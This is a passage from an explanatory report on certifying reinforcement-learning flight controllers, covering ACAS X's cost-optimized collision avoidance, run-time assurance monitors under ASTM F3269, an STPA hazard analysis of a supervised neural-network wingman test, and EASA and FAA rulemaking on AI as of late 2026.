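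Design errors are especially hard to express as probabilities. When a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts "development assurance", a planned process for finding errors in requirements, design and implementation. The process is more rigorous when a malfunction would have worse consequences. In conventional software, engineers can trace each requirement to the code that implements it, but no particular set of weights in a neural network implements a requirement such as "stay below the ceiling".

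### ACAS X

The best precedent for accepting an optimized average is ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems designed to succeed TCAS II, the established airliner system. When another aircraft comes too close, the airliner version of ACAS X tells the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. RTCA and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write avionics standards, published a joint standard for the airliner version in 2018.

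The designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process. The state includes the two aircraft's relative altitude, their vertical speeds and the time until they lose horizontal separation. A near mid-air collision, in which they pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has a very large cost. Alerts and changes of instruction have smaller costs. A computer then works backwards from the closest approach to find the expected total cost of each instruction a in each state s:

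$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The results go into a table. Sensor readings in flight are uncertain, so the software averages the table's penalties over the states the aircraft might be in and chooses the instruction with the lowest average.

ACAS X uses fixed penalties in this optimization, with no constraint on the average number of collisions. If the penalty is 1 for a near collision and 0.01 for an alert, the system alerts only when doing so reduces the chance of a near collision by more than one percentage point. Designers accept some collision risk because needless alerts can disrupt traffic and make pilots less likely to follow later alerts. They adjusted the penalties after seeing how the system performed in simulation.

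The main evidence comes from simulated encounters drawn from statistical models of recorded air traffic. Engineers run the same encounters with and without the system and calculate

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\Pr[\text{near collision with the system}]}{\Pr[\text{near collision without it}]}.$$

Suppose a million encounters produce 2,000 near collisions without the system and 200 with it, a risk ratio of 0.1. Of those 200, perhaps 150 would have happened anyway and the system's instructions caused the other 50. The ratio does not separate these two groups, so analysts also examine the near collisions that the system causes. Flight tests and alert rates provide further evidence that the ratio cannot.

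Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory also used proof to check a version of the ACAS X table. They worked out conditions under which an instruction is safe, proved them for a simplified model of flight, and found cases where the table's instruction conflicted with them. Such a comparison can find a bad entry that has almost no effect on the average.

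The success of ACAS X supports optimizing an average for an extra layer of protection, but not giving the main controller a budget for breaking limits. ACAS X acts after air traffic control and the pilots' normal planning have failed to keep two aircraft apart, so cutting the remaining risk by 90% is a clear improvement. If near collisions would otherwise occur once in 10 million hours, a ratio of 0.1 reduces them to once in 100 million. A learned flight controller, however, acts throughout the flight and can create dangers that would not otherwise exist.

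### Run-time assurance as a certification argument

ASTM F3269, a standard practice from ASTM International, sets out how a simple, trusted system can supervise a complex one. The 2017 first edition covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems in general. A monitor checks the complex function and switches to a recovery function before the aircraft leaves its safe limits. Engineers then concentrate their certification evidence on the monitor, the switch, the recovery function and the data these use.

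*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes this approach as a "near-term certification path" for autonomous controllers. The supervisor does not get harder to verify as the network grows, and engineers need not verify it again when they change the network. The method already protects human pilots. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 lost consciousness while turning at nearly 9 g, and the automatic ground collision avoidance system recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

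The same tutorial says that run-time assurance should increase confidence in safety, but that some confidence in the main controller is still needed. The rule on single failures leads to the same conclusion.

Engineers have to show that the supervisor itself has the correct limits, that the aircraft always has a recovery available when the monitor acts, and that the software responds in time. They also need to check that a correct recovery from one danger does not cause another. For example, a turn away from closed airspace could put the aircraft in front of its wingman.

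### A hazard analysis of a supervised neural network

In their hazard analysis, Hobbs and colleagues examined this kind of interaction before anyone built the system. They considered a proposed flight test called Have Leash, in which a network trained by reinforcement learning would bring a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted leader. A filter would prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside its permitted airspace. The test aircraft would be either the VISTA F-16 or a modified Learjet.

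Besides the filter, the test aircraft would have its own monitor, which would switch off the network and the filter if the aircraft left a restricted part of its flight envelope. A safety pilot on board could also take control at any time.

The team used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding accidents that can happen even when every component works. Analysts draw the controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. For each command, they ask whether it would be unsafe to give it, omit it, give it too early or late, or continue it for too long or too short a time. They then work out how each unsafe command could arise and write requirements to prevent it.

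A filter that turns the wingman away from the leader could send the wingman across the airspace boundary if it acts when there is no danger. If it acts too late, the aircraft could collide, and if it stops too soon, the network could steer the wingman straight back towards the leader. A calculation of how often the filter's processor fails would not include any of these three errors.

STPA produces safety requirements rather than a failure rate, so it cannot by itself show that a system meets the 10⁻⁹ target. The analysis also covered only a test flight, so it provides only part of what an operational aircraft would need. The test would be in daylight and good visibility, with no other traffic nearby except a camera aircraft at a safe distance. The leader would fly a planned manoeuvre, and altitude limits would rule out hitting the ground.

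An airline could not assume the same protection from a safety pilot. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew error. It accepts crew action as a safeguard if the crew can recognise the problem, has enough time and does not face an excessive workload. The crew of Qantas Flight 72 had no chance to provide that safeguard before the first pitch-down.

### Rules for reinforcement learning in late 2026

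As of late 2026, European draft guidance covers reinforcement learning, but the proposed rules do not yet. The European regulator published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, reinforcement learning will follow later, and the rules so far cover supervised learning, which trains a network on examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in data without such answers.

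Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not yet responded to them or published a second proposal that would apply the framework to particular parts of aviation, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

The separate draft guidance is Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper on AI, released in June 2026. EASA (2026) says the draft adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which a human may be remote or absent during operation. Comments were due by 12 August. A developer can use the draft to see what evidence EASA may want, but cannot treat it as a settled way to obtain approval.

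The two documents may not fully cover a learned autopilot that a pilot supervises. The proposed rules cover systems that act automatically under human oversight, but they do not yet cover reinforcement learning. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said that AI cannot lower safety expectations. It also acknowledged that engineers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking down its requirements, as they do for conventional systems.

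The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee on AI has taken a similarly gradual approach. It restricted the planned first issue of its process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, to supervised learning that finishes before a system enters service. This excludes reinforcement learning, even if the finished policy never changes in flight.

The FAA appears to have no published method for approving flight controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles and plans but no detailed means of compliance. In November 2026, the agency's head said it was exploring the use of AI to help certify new kinds of aircraft (Daleo, 2026, in *Bedford*). That would help regulators do their work, but it would not establish how to approve a learned controller.

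An applicant can still propose a method, because the FAA's advisory circular is voluntary and the agency can write special conditions for novel designs. But a learned controller could not rely on the simpler analysis the FAA allows for systems that closely resemble ones with a good service record. For now, the applicant would have to negotiate what evidence is required case by case, and most of the safety argument would probably depend on a conventional supervisor.
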